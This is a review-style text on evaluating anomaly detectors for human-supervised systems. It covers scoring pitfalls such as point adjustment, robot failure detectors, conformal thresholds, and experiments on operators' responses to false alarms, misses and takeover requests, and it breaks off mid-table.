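For human-on-the-loop systems, the most useful score is the share of anomalies flagged while action is still possible. To calculate it, testers need the time budget for each anomaly and an assumption about how long the operator takes to respond. The wildlife replay comes close to providing this. Animals fled in four of the seven flights, and Kline and colleagues found that the first alert would have come 22 to 91 seconds before the animals fled, with a mean of 51. A pilot who needed 5 seconds to respond would have had time to act in all four cases, but one who needed 30 would have been too late at least once. The score therefore depends on the assumed response time, which a single percentage would not show.

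### The dispute over point adjustment

Many detectors monitor a time series, such as the pressure in a vessel, and testers label every reading as normal or anomalous. If an anomaly lasts for 500 readings and the detector flags 10 of them, its recall is only 2%, although one alert might be all the operator needs.

In 2018 Xu and colleagues introduced a scoring correction called point adjustment. If the detector flags any reading within an anomaly, it gets credit for every reading in that anomaly. The reasoning was that an operator who receives one alert can examine the data and find the rest of the anomaly (Sørbø and Ruocco, *Navigating the Metric Maze*, 2023). In an illustration in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector.

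Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that under this protocol even random scores could rival the best published methods. A small example makes it clear why. Take 10,000 readings that include two anomalies of 500 readings each, and a detector that ignores the data and flags 1% of readings at random. It will flag about 90 normal readings and 10 anomalous ones. The chance that it flags at least one reading in an anomaly of length L, if it flags a share f of all readings, is

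1 − (1 − f)^L

Here that is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%, so it will almost certainly "detect" both anomalies.

| How testers count | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading separately | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 92% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Precision by reading, recall by anomaly | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |

Point adjustment credits one lucky flag in a 500-reading anomaly with all 500 readings, but counts a false alarm as only one error. It also hides detection delay, because a flag on the last reading of an anomaly gets as much credit as a flag on the first. One alert per anomaly may still be enough, and for such cases Sørbø and Ruocco recommend the count in the last row, which credits each anomaly once and does not inflate precision.

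Kim and colleagues proposed keeping the adjustment but applying it only if the detector flags at least K% of the anomaly. With K at 20, the random detector would need 100 flags in one anomaly, and it averages 5. But this rule also denies the adjustment to a detector that gives one prompt alert and then stops, which may be exactly what an operator wants.

Another variant counts an anomaly as detected only if the detector flags one of its first k readings. With k at 10, the random detector would succeed about 10% of the time. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead gives less credit the later the flag comes. These two reforms suit human-supervised systems best, because a late alert loses value in the score as it does in practice.

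Several newer measures drop point adjustment. Affiliation F1 credits flags that are close in time to an anomaly. Volume under the surface (VUS) averages the area under a curve over different tolerances for timing errors. The curve is the ROC curve in one version and the precision-recall curve in another, called VUS-PR.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested on 250 recordings whether random detectors could score well on these measures too. A random detector run once reached 90% of the best real detector's score on 11% of recordings under affiliation F1 and on 2% under VUS-PR. Lyu then ran random detectors 41 times per recording and kept the best score, as a researcher might by trying many random seeds and reporting only the best result. The random detector then reached the 90% mark on 98% of recordings under affiliation F1, about 76% under point adjustment, 60% under the ROC version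 of VUS, and 8% under VUS-PR.

The difference arises because each recording contains only one anomaly, typically covering about 0.3% of the readings. A random detector's ROC area varies widely around 0.5 from one try to the next, so the best of many tries can be very high, but its precision stays close to 0.3% on every try. On NAB, another benchmark, however, the best VUS-PR from 41 random tries came close to that of the best real detector on a quarter of the recordings.

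Lyu also found that affiliation F1 scores stayed close to the maximum even when the flags were off by four times the typical length of an anomaly. An error of that size may be harmless when an analyst is searching old data, but an alert that late could be useless to an operator.

Researchers have at least partly changed their practice. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, uses VUS-PR to select the methods it compares. But Yang and colleagues (2025) still saw a need to warn, in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, that point adjustment can give random predictions high scores.

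### Detecting failures in robot arms

A vision-language-action model converts camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a cube in a bowl, directly into robot movements. According to Gu and colleagues, these models succeed on 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones, so a robot that uses one needs a way to detect when it is failing.

Their detector, SAFE, reads the numbers the model computes internally while choosing a movement. They found that these numbers drift into the same region when the robot is failing, whatever the task. A small neural network turns them into a failure score in less than a millisecond. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

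Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on some tasks and tested it on others. On a real robot arm they used 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and kept three tasks out of training. In simulation, the better version of SAFE had an average ROC area of 0.78 on new tasks, so a failed run outscored a successful one 78% of the time. The best alternative reached 0.74. An earlier comparison, FAIL-Detect, had favoured two other methods, RND and LogpZO, for robots that do only one task. Gu and colleagues adapted both methods, which scored 0.66 and 0.71 on new tasks.

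These areas don't measure how early an alert comes, because they are calculated from the highest score at any point in the run. Gu and colleagues therefore also compared the timing of SAFE's alerts with when a person thought the robot had failed or needed help. They found that SAFE could flag failures early, possibly before they happened. But an early flag on a run that later fails could also be a false alarm that happened to come before the failure. In their examples from the real arm, the flags came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip.

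*FailureSpot* (2026) examines timing more closely. Its detector scores each moment of a run, and the test measures the accuracy of those scores instead of giving one result per run. The test also compares the average time of the first flag with the average time at which failures began.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested detectors on robots faced with added clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. Their own detector, also called SAFECAST, is SAFE with some of these variations added to the data used for training and for setting the threshold. The table shows F1 scores for two robot models in simulation and two on a real arm.

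| Detector | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The added variety helped in all four cases, but for π0 on the real arm, flagging every run scored better than either detector. More than half of those runs failed, which favors flagging everything. The detectors' scores are also averages over nine threshold settings, some strict enough to miss many failures, so a well-chosen setting might do better. Even so, a detector that worked well in simulation was much less useful on a real arm in changed surroundings.

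### What a conformal threshold guarantees

All three robot detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which uses past successful runs to limit false alarms. In the simplest version, testers collect 99 successful runs, note the highest failure score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The robot detectors use a threshold that changes during the run, since normal scores can change too, but the method still limits false alarms to at most a chosen share of successful runs, called α.

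This guarantee does not limit missed failures. A detector that produced random scores would get the same guarantee and miss about 95% of them. An α of 5% does not mean that a flagged run has a 95% chance of failing, because that chance also depends on how common failures are. The limit on false alarms applies per run, so a robot that performs one-minute tasks all day could give three false alarms an hour.

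The guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the calibration runs. Gu and colleagues set their threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, where the guarantee does not strictly hold. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that more varied calibration runs improved detection, but acknowledge that the added variety does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

Small calibration sets also limit how low a false-alarm rate the method can guarantee. For π0 on the real arm, Rajaprakash and colleagues had 14 successful calibration runs in ordinary conditions, so the method cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 15, or about 7%.

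### A cautious manoeuvre while the operator responds

The boat monitor was a small part of the study by Christensen and colleagues. They mainly tested what the boat should do between the alert and the operator's takeover. Stopping is not always safe at sea. Ordinary collision avoidance works with positions and distances, so it may not account for the meaning of a flag that warns of divers.

After an alert, software marks the camera image with up to 15 short, numbered paths, all on open water. A vision-language model describes the hazard and chooses either to follow a path or to hold position. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any time. If the model fails to answer properly, the boat holds position and notifies the operator.

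The researchers tested a range of models on 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four types: a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The scenes with flags and people were real photographs, while an AI image editor had added the fires and signs. Another AI model compared each answer with a short human description and gave it an awareness score from 0 to 1. Half of the score was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for its implications and a quarter for a sensible action.

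The highest score was 0.87, from a version of GPT-5 that took 59 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds, so the extra time improved the score only slightly. Among answers about diver flags, 64% were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 30% for people in the water, 12% for signs and 1% for fires. The models did worst on flags and people in the water, the two kinds of scene that were real rather than edited. The researchers think this is mainly because flags and distant swimmers are small and easy to confuse with buoys, but they accept that edited images may also be easier. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

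Choosing a path was harder than describing the danger. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene, and an option counted as acceptable if 60% of them approved. The best model, taking the majority of three answers, chose an acceptable option in 68% of scenes. Always holding position would have been acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard would have been acceptable in 50%. The test had 40 scenes, so the margin of error is wide (52% to 80% for the model) and the model's advantage over these simple rules is uncertain.

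For the ten fire scenes, the researchers also simulated the boat's movement. After a minute, the boat was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire if it followed the model's choices, and 4.3 metres closer if it kept course. Results for the model's choices ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away. Holding position kept the distance unchanged, so the benefit over stopping was modest.

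The sea trial consisted of five runs with a diver flag. The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, the boat followed it, and an operator on shore then took over and steered to the dock. The parts worked together on a real boat, but the researchers raised the alert by hand, so the trial did not test whether the monitor would have detected the flag.

### After the alert

A detector's score in these tests does not depend on whether an operator responds to its alerts, so some studies assume a response. Kline and colleagues estimated that their alerts could cut the time animals spent disturbed from 14 seconds to 1 second per flight. This assumes that the pilot would pause or retreat within 5 seconds and that the animals would then settle. Their simulated pilot never overlooks an alert or decides that it is false, although they built the system because real pilots are too busy flying to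 watch the whole herd.

Operators took part in the sea trial, but they were talking through their actions for the researchers in a single prepared scenario, which is very different from supervising an uneventful voyage. Even then, they had trouble dividing their attention between the map and the camera view. They wanted shorter text, the hazard marked on the camera image, and a display that always showed whether they or the boat had control. Five runs are too few to show how often an operator would overlook such an alert, misunderstand it or respond too late.

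## Experiments on false alarms and missed anomalies

Psychologists study how people respond to a detector that makes mistakes by choosing the mistakes in advance and having volunteers use the detector. This lets them compare the effects of false alarms and misses, which is hard to do with a real detector because nobody controls its errors.

### The standard experiment

Participants in these experiments do two tasks at once. Typically, they use a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a screen while also reporting real faults shown on a gauge. A detector monitors the gauge and sounds an alert if the reading seems to be out of range. In many experiments participants can also read the gauge themselves, but only by looking away from the target. One group might have a detector that gives 20 false alarms, while another group has one that misses 20 faults.

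The next table shows invented results for one participant over 200 short periods.

| Detector | Gauge | Periods | She reported a fault | She did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Out of range | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Alert | Normal | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Silence | Normal | 130 | 6 | 124 |
| Silence | Out of range | 10 | 3 | 7 |

The operator reported a fault after 48 of 60 alerts, a compliance rate of 80%. She reported nothing in 131 of 140 silent periods, a reliance rate of 94%.

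Researchers can't tell from these percentages whether she trusted the detector or looked at the gauge and agreed with it, so some count only the responses she made without looking. If she acted on 24 of the 60 alerts without checking the gauge, her "blind compliance" is 40%. Researchers also measure how quickly she responds and how well she steers while the detector is silent. If her steering gets worse during silences, she is probably watching the gauge instead of relying on the detector.

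### How often people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students showed probability matching, meaning they responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none. Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the paper, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also affected response rates, but only modestly.

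Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, but responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If 25% are true, matching means ignoring three-quarters of the real anomalies.

An average across people can also look like matching when few of them are matching. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which took some mental arithmetic, while a detector checked containers of the finished product. Each group's alarms had a predictive value of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the students could not check whether an alarm was right.

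In the second half of the session, the average response rate ranged from 16% of alarms in the 10% group to nearly all of them in the 70% and 90% groups. But most students either responded to at least 90% of their alarms or ignored at least 90%. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, 16 students ignored nearly every alarm, 3 responded to nearly every one, and 16 fell in between. The students had practised with feedback, had seen a table of the detector's actual errors, and were paid according to their score. These conditions may have helped them see that all-or-nothing responses paid best.

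People may also need time to settle on a strategy. Schuler and Yang had 41 participants look for people in drone photographs during 100 ten-second periods, while also doing a joystick task. The detector was right 70% of the time when it gave an alert and 84% of the time when it stayed silent. Between the first and last quarters of the session, the rate of blind compliance (following an alert without checking) rose from 29% to 54%, and that of blind reliance (trusting the detector's silence without checking) rose from 44% to 65%. By the end, about 15 participants followed nearly every alert without checking and about as many hardly ever did, so few were close to the 54% average. Participants' scores for finding people barely changed over the session, while their joystick scores rose by 29%. They seem to have used the detector mainly to free up attention for the joystick task.

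Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments. Blind compliance rose by about 7 points for each 10-point rise in the predictive value of alerts, and blind reliance rose by about 9 points for each 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct. In a new experiment with 125 people, participants adjusted separately to the quality of alerts and of silences, and moved towards the strategy that theory predicted would score best. Telling them the detector's reliability made them adapt only slightly faster.

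They could adapt because they learned after every period whether they had been right. A remote assistant who declines to intervene may never find out whether the vehicle needed help, and so may adapt more slowly or settle on a worse strategy.

### Do false alarms do more harm than misses?

Joachim Meyer argued in papers published in 2001 and 2004 that compliance and reliance are separate responses, and that false alarms reduce compliance while misses reduce reliance. If a detector never misses a fault, the operator has no reason to watch the gauge while the detector is silent, even if it gives many false alarms.

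Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in four groups. The students steered with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The test had 80 periods of 30 seconds, half of which contained a fault. One group had no detector and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had detectors that were right 60% of the time. One of these gave 32 false alarms and missed no faults, while the other missed 32 of the 40 faults and gave no false alarms. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

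| Result | No detector | Perfect detector | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to report a fault | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time when a true alert sounded | no alerts | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity to faults (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students whose detector gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alert as those with a perfect detector, probably because they checked the gauge first. The students who got false alarms also detected faults less accurately than students with no detector. Misses did not reduce compliance in this way, since students with the miss-prone detector acted on its rare alerts at once.

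Unexpectedly, students with the false-alarm-prone detector steered worse when it was silent than those with the perfect detector, even though it never missed an anomaly. False alarms had apparently reduced their reliance on the detector's silence as well as their compliance with its alarms. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had found a similar effect. Frequent false alarms led pilots of simulated drones to look more at the gauges and less at their other tasks.

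Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms did more harm than misses, but the comparison was not quite even. The two imperfect detectors made the same number of errors, yet the one prone to false alarms sounded 72 times and the one prone to misses only 8. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the sounds themselves may have disturbed the steering. They also suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and then distrust everything the detector does. The groups were small, and the difference in steering between the two detectors was not statistically significant, so the case that false alarms are worse rests mainly on the gauge task.

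Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance in any of their four experiments, which had 256 participants in total. But they had not designed the experiments to look for this effect and might have missed it. They varied the alarms' predictive value by changing how common faults were, so in the groups with the most false alarms, the absence of an alarm was also the most reliable sign that nothing was wrong. This could have increased reliance enough to hide a reduction caused by the false alarms. They also cite later experiments, including one that Meyer co-authored, in which false alarms did affect reliance. The effect of false alarms on compliance is therefore much better established than their effect on reliance.

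"More harm" here also means slower and less accurate work in a laboratory, where an unreported fault hurts nobody. For the drone operator, one missed battery failure could easily be worse than 32 interruptions.

### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that operators do better without a detector when its reliability is below about 70%. Reliability here is the share of all cases that the detector gets right, counting both alerts and silences. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes how the estimate was made. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies, each comparing people who had an imperfect detector with people who had none. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending on whether the detector made performance significantly worse or better. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a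 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies to help the US Federal Aviation Administration decide whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to put on controllers' radar displays. They used the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation instead of statistical significance, which depends heavily on sample size. Their line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Even that interval may be too narrow, because they treated the 34 comparisons as independent although many came from the same study.

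Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the results. At 67% reliability, the benefit was about 3 standard deviations in a visual search experiment but almost zero in an experiment with certified air traffic controllers.

Only two of the 12 studies found that a detector made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues described above. Without these two studies, the line would not cross zero and there would be no threshold. The 70% figure may therefore reflect how busy people perform in flight simulations more than how detectors affect performance in general.

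Reliability is also a misleading measure when anomalies are rare, because every correct silence counts toward it. In the drone battery example, the detector at the 1% setting is 99% reliable, although 91% of its alerts are false. A detector that never gave an alert would be 99.9% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the aircraft tool. It passed the 65% mark if they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and failed if they counted none. The predictive value of alerts would mean more to a controller, but across these studies it had no clear relationship with the benefit of having a detector, so neither measure gives designers a threshold for a new system.

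### Letting operators check, and grading the alarms

Operators may ignore alarms because they cannot tell which are true. Manzey and colleagues tested whether access to the raw data would help. They gave 80 new participants the option to open an image that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Each check took about 8 seconds, during which participants could not order chemicals.

The tendency to ignore alarms almost disappeared when participants could check an image. In the first experiment, students whose alarms had a predictive value of 10% ended up ignoring 84% of them. With the image available, a similar group checked almost every alarm and made the right decision 98% of the time. Without checking, they could have expected to be right at most 90% of the time, by ignoring every alarm and missing every real fault.

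But checking slowed participants down. In the three groups with the least reliable alarms, they completed an average of 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment, a drop of 19%. They kept checking even when nine out of ten checks revealed a false alarm, although the payment scheme penalised misses and false alarms equally. Participants whose alarms were right 90% of the time often acted without checking. They seemed more willing to risk an unnecessary repair than a missed fault.

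In a third experiment, with 60 people, each check took about 14 seconds instead of 8, which made surprisingly little difference. In a fourth, another 60 people had an extra task at the same time. This time the group with a predictive value of 10% ignored most of its alarms, and 3 of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. Raw data therefore helps only if operators have time to look at it, and they may have the least time in an emergency.

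The extra task also affected how people treated silences. When the share of correct silences fell from 98% to 93%, participants in the second experiment went from checking almost none of the containers the detector hadn't flagged to checking about 40%. Those with the extra task checked only about 9%. A few misses can make operators monitor a system by hand again, but busy operators may keep relying on the detector.

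In these experiments, the raw data always showed whether there was an anomaly. But a drone's voltage graph may be as ambiguous to the operator as it was to the detector, in which case checking it would take time without resolving the uncertainty.

Another remedy is a likelihood alarm, which shows how strong the evidence is. It might show red when an anomaly is probable and amber when one is only possible. In the drone example, the designers could use two of the thresholds together, with red alerts at the 0.01% setting and amber alerts at the 1% setting.

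| Alert | Number per 100,000 checks | Real failures | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 92 | 82 | 89% |
| Amber | 1,006 | 17 | 2% |
| Both | 1,098 | 99 | 9% |

The detector gives the same 1,098 alerts as before, but the operator now knows which 92 need immediate action. She can check the voltage graph for the others. Manzey and colleagues report that likelihood alarms significantly improve decisions when operators have no other information. In laboratory comparisons, people have also trusted likelihood alarms more than single-level alarms and done better at their other tasks. But operators may stop looking at amber alerts, since 98% of them are false, and miss the 17 real failures among them. An average over all alerts could hide this, so testers should report responses to each level separately.

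### When removing an alert led to more intervention

In most of these experiments an alert prompts people to act, but Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found one that seemed to discourage action. They asked 24 people to supervise simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes each. Participants watched video from each vehicle and decided when one was stuck and needed to be handed to a remote driver.

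The vehicles often stopped for ordinary reasons, such as traffic lights or passengers getting out. A timer showed how long each had been stopped, and a text message gave the reason. After 10 seconds, the border of the video usually turned amber. Bogg and Birrell expected this alert to help people notice vehicles in trouble. To test this, they omitted the alert from one long stop near the end of each session. Half of these stops were designed to prompt an intervention, and the rest needed none.

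Without the alert, participants intervened more often, both when the vehicle seemed to need help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more of the stuck vehicles. They think that watching a stationary vehicle creates a growing urge to act, and that the alert's amber border relieved this urge by showing that the vehicle had detected the stop. Consistent with this, the likelihood of an intervention was strongly correlated with the length of the stop (r = 0.83). More than half of all unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and gave participants no sign of progress.

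The colours suggest a simpler explanation. Participants had learned that green meant the vehicle was moving and amber meant it had stopped but would probably move again soon, so the amber alert was reassuring. When the alert was missing, the border stayed green although the video and timer showed that the vehicle had stopped. A participant could reasonably have concluded that something was wrong with it. Each vehicle's stops without an alert also always came last, so tiredness or a change of attitude late in the session might have contributed. The result is therefore weak evidence that alerts in general calm operators, but it does show that the effect of an alert depends on what operators think its absence means.

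The experiment also shows why researchers need to count unnecessary interventions. If Bogg and Birrell had counted only failures to help stuck vehicles, removing the alert would have looked like an improvement. In the invented results at the start of this section, the participant failed to report 9 of 50 faults and reported 16 that did not exist. She could have avoided all 9 failures by reporting a fault in every period, but she would then have made 150 unnecessary reports.

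Even a low rate of unnecessary intervention can take up much of an operator's time when real problems are rare. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle sent a help request, and 6% of the time when it did not. Suppose a fleet makes 500 stops, and vehicles need help and request it at only 10 of them. An operator who intervenes at the same rates will step in at about 9 of those 10 stops and about 29 of the other 490, so about three-quarters of her interventions will be unnecessary. Each unnecessary intervention delays passengers and occupies a remote driver whom another vehicle may need. Some also create new risks, such as landing a working drone in a field.

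### From a laboratory session to a working shift

Participants in these experiments saw far more anomalies than most operators do. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, each student encountered 40 faults in 40 minutes. At the rate in the drone battery example, an operator supervising one drone would see a failure about once every 17 hours. At the 1% setting she would also get about ten false alarms in that time, so they would largely determine her opinion of the detector. The laboratory results might therefore underestimate how far her compliance would fall. She would probably also respond more slowly than people who expect a fault every minute.

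The sessions were also short. Manzey and colleagues' participants were willing to check alarms that were 90% false over two blocks of about 13 minutes, which does not show that they would still do so after six months. But people who work with a system for months may learn to recognise its typical false alarms, which a student has little chance to do in an hour.

The stakes in these experiments were a few points or euros, and most participants were students. Professionals who could be blamed for an accident might respond to alarms that students would ignore, or intervene unnecessarily to protect themselves. Laboratory response rates are therefore a poor guide to the rates in a particular control room, even where the direction of an effect is well established. The direction may not always hold outside the laboratory, since a study of air traffic control records found no decline in response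 after false alerts.

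## Experiments on response time and on supervising several machines

An operator who takes an alert seriously may still act too late. Researchers have measured response times mostly in drivers of automated cars, and in smaller numbers of pilots, ferry operators and people supervising groups of robots.

### What a takeover time measures

In a typical experiment, a volunteer reads or uses a phone in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. A takeover request then sounds, perhaps because a crashed car is blocking the lane ahead. Researchers can measure how long the driver takes to look at the road, put her hands on the wheel, first steer or brake, and bring the car under steady control.

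Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments that timed the driver's first steering, braking or button press, the most common measure of take-over time. Many researchers record a response once the wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%. A startled driver can do either before she has checked her mirrors or understood the hazard, so the first action may come well before she is ready to drive. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or swerved dangerously.

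The 129 experiments had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average takeover times. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, covered 25 studies. Its takeover times ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds, with a mean of 2.96.

Much of this variation comes from experimental conditions. The next table shows how average takeover time changed when researchers varied one condition within the same study.

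| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s slower |
| Phone or other device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Driver can predict the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s faster |
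| Request by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, predictable requests and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device has more support. Zhang and colleagues also found it when they compared different studies, and they recommend that drivers not hold devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

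### Why people respond faster when they have less time

The lead time is the time from the takeover request to the collision or other limit. The four most common lead times in Eriksson and Stanton's review were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, and the corresponding average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, with an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency.

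They think this is mainly because drivers with plenty of time have no reason to hurry. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. A driver with that much time can adjust her seat and look around before taking the wheel, which probably makes the takeover safer. This average doesn't show that drivers need 20 seconds, and an average of 1.14 seconds doesn't show that they can take over safely that quickly.

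A second reason is statistical. Researchers leave drivers who never respond out of the average, because they have no takeover time. Suppose drivers have a median response time of 3 seconds and a sigma of 0.6, as in the earlier time-margin example, whatever the lead time. Their true mean is 3.6 seconds. With a lead time of 10 seconds, about 2% respond too late and the others average 3.4 seconds. With a lead time of 5 seconds, 20% respond too late and the others average 2.7 seconds, because more of the slow drivers crash before responding and are left out. Zhang and colleagues mention that participants sometimes failed to respond, but not how often, so this may explain only a small part of the pattern.

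Drivers tend to take over faster when they have less lead time, so an average takeover time depends on the experiment as well as on the drivers. If researchers test one alert with a 4-second lead time and another with 10 seconds, the first will probably look better even if the two are equally good. An engineer could also make the circular mistake of shortening the lead time, seeing drivers respond faster, and concluding that they never needed the extra time.

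It would be more useful to know how many drivers have not taken over safely by the end of a fixed lead time. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish every individual time, which would make this easier to calculate. Their own data allow a rough estimate for the driver's first action. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean takeover time was typically about 12% higher than the median. If the times follow a log-normal curve, this implies a sigma of about 0.48. With a lead time of 7 seconds and a mean takeover time of 3.04 seconds, about 2% of first actions would come after the deadline, and others would come just before it, too late for braking to help.

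This estimate is probably too low, since the averages exclude people who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may result from very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe lead time. They cite one earlier review in which anything under 7 seconds was considered too short for a fully distracted driver, and another in which 10 seconds seemed adequate. The rules for automated lane keeping also use 10 seconds.

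People seem to need longer to take over on ships. Early experiments on highly automated inland vessels, cited by Christensen and colleagues, suggest that takeovers can last more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* notes that estimates of around 20 seconds assume the person taking over is already in the control room. Some designs would instead keep a small crew on board and call them when needed, so the response time would include getting to the controls. Christensen and colleagues also cite a survey about conventional merchant ships in which the estimates ran to minutes.

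### When the alert itself comes late

Most takeover experiments measure response time from the takeover request, so they do not show how much a slow detector worsens the outcome. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, varied the detection delay in a simple flight simulation.

Participants watched an autopilot keep an aircraft's nose on a moving target. A fault then made the aircraft slower to respond to its controls, so the autopilot could no longer follow the target well. When an alert sounded, participants pressed a button and took over with a joystick. Fifteen people, mostly students, experienced a harsh fault, and three experienced a mild one. They flew with three alert timings: immediately after the fault, when software detected an unusual change in how much control movement the aircraft had left, and later still.

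| Fault | Detection delay | Response time | Average error after the fault | Increase in error around the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0 s | 0.98 s | 354 | 82 |
| Harsh | 1.1 s | 0.99 s | 348 | 26 |
| Harsh | 5.5 s | 1.07 s | 383 | 216 |
| Mild | 0 s | 1.02 s | 236 | 209 |
| Mild | 6.2 s | 0.95 s | 217 | 203 |
| Mild | 10 s | 1.06 s | 259 | 196 |

The error is the distance between the aircraft's nose and the target, on a different scale for each fault. The last column compares the 10 seconds after the fault began with the 10 seconds before.

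Response times stayed close to 1 second whatever the delay. Participants did not have to decide whether the alert was right or work out what had gone wrong, so they responded about as quickly as people can. The detector accounted for nearly all the difference in when they took over.

With the harsh fault, the error over the rest of the flight was largest after the latest alert, at 8% to 10% higher than after the other two. This difference is uncertain because the standard errors were about 15. Even a late takeover seems to have been better than none, since the error reached 478 when the autopilot flew alone in a separate simulation.

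Eraslan and colleagues conclude that pilots should not take over too late, but may not need to take over immediately. The evidence for the second point is weaker. A delay of 1.1 seconds gave a much smoother start than no delay (26 against 82), but the error over the whole flight was almost the same. With the mild fault, the timing of the alert made little difference to the increase in error. Their measurement method partly explains this. After the 10-second delay, participants took over about 11 seconds into the fault, when the 10-second measuring period had already ended. The smoothness figure for that delay, 196, therefore describes the autopilot alone and not how smoothly participants took over.

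### Do warnings make it possible to supervise more robots?

An operator supervising several machines has to find the one that needs help before she can respond. In *Show Me What's Wrong* (2024), Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues tested whether warnings make this easier. Their participants, mostly university students, supervised three or six simulated robots on a map, with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes in each of the four conditions. The researchers recruited 22 people but excluded one who preferred to watch the robots without intervening.

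Every 5 seconds, a robot began to drift off its planned path at a 15-degree angle. After 6 seconds it either corrected itself or stopped, unless the participant had already sent it back. Participants could always see the drift on the map. In the conditions with warnings, an orange icon also appeared beside the robot's name. The next table shows how much longer participants took to send a drifting robot back than in the easiest condition. The researchers measured from the start of the drift, so the times include the time taken to notice it.

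| Robots | Warnings | Extra time before correcting a drift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Comparison condition |
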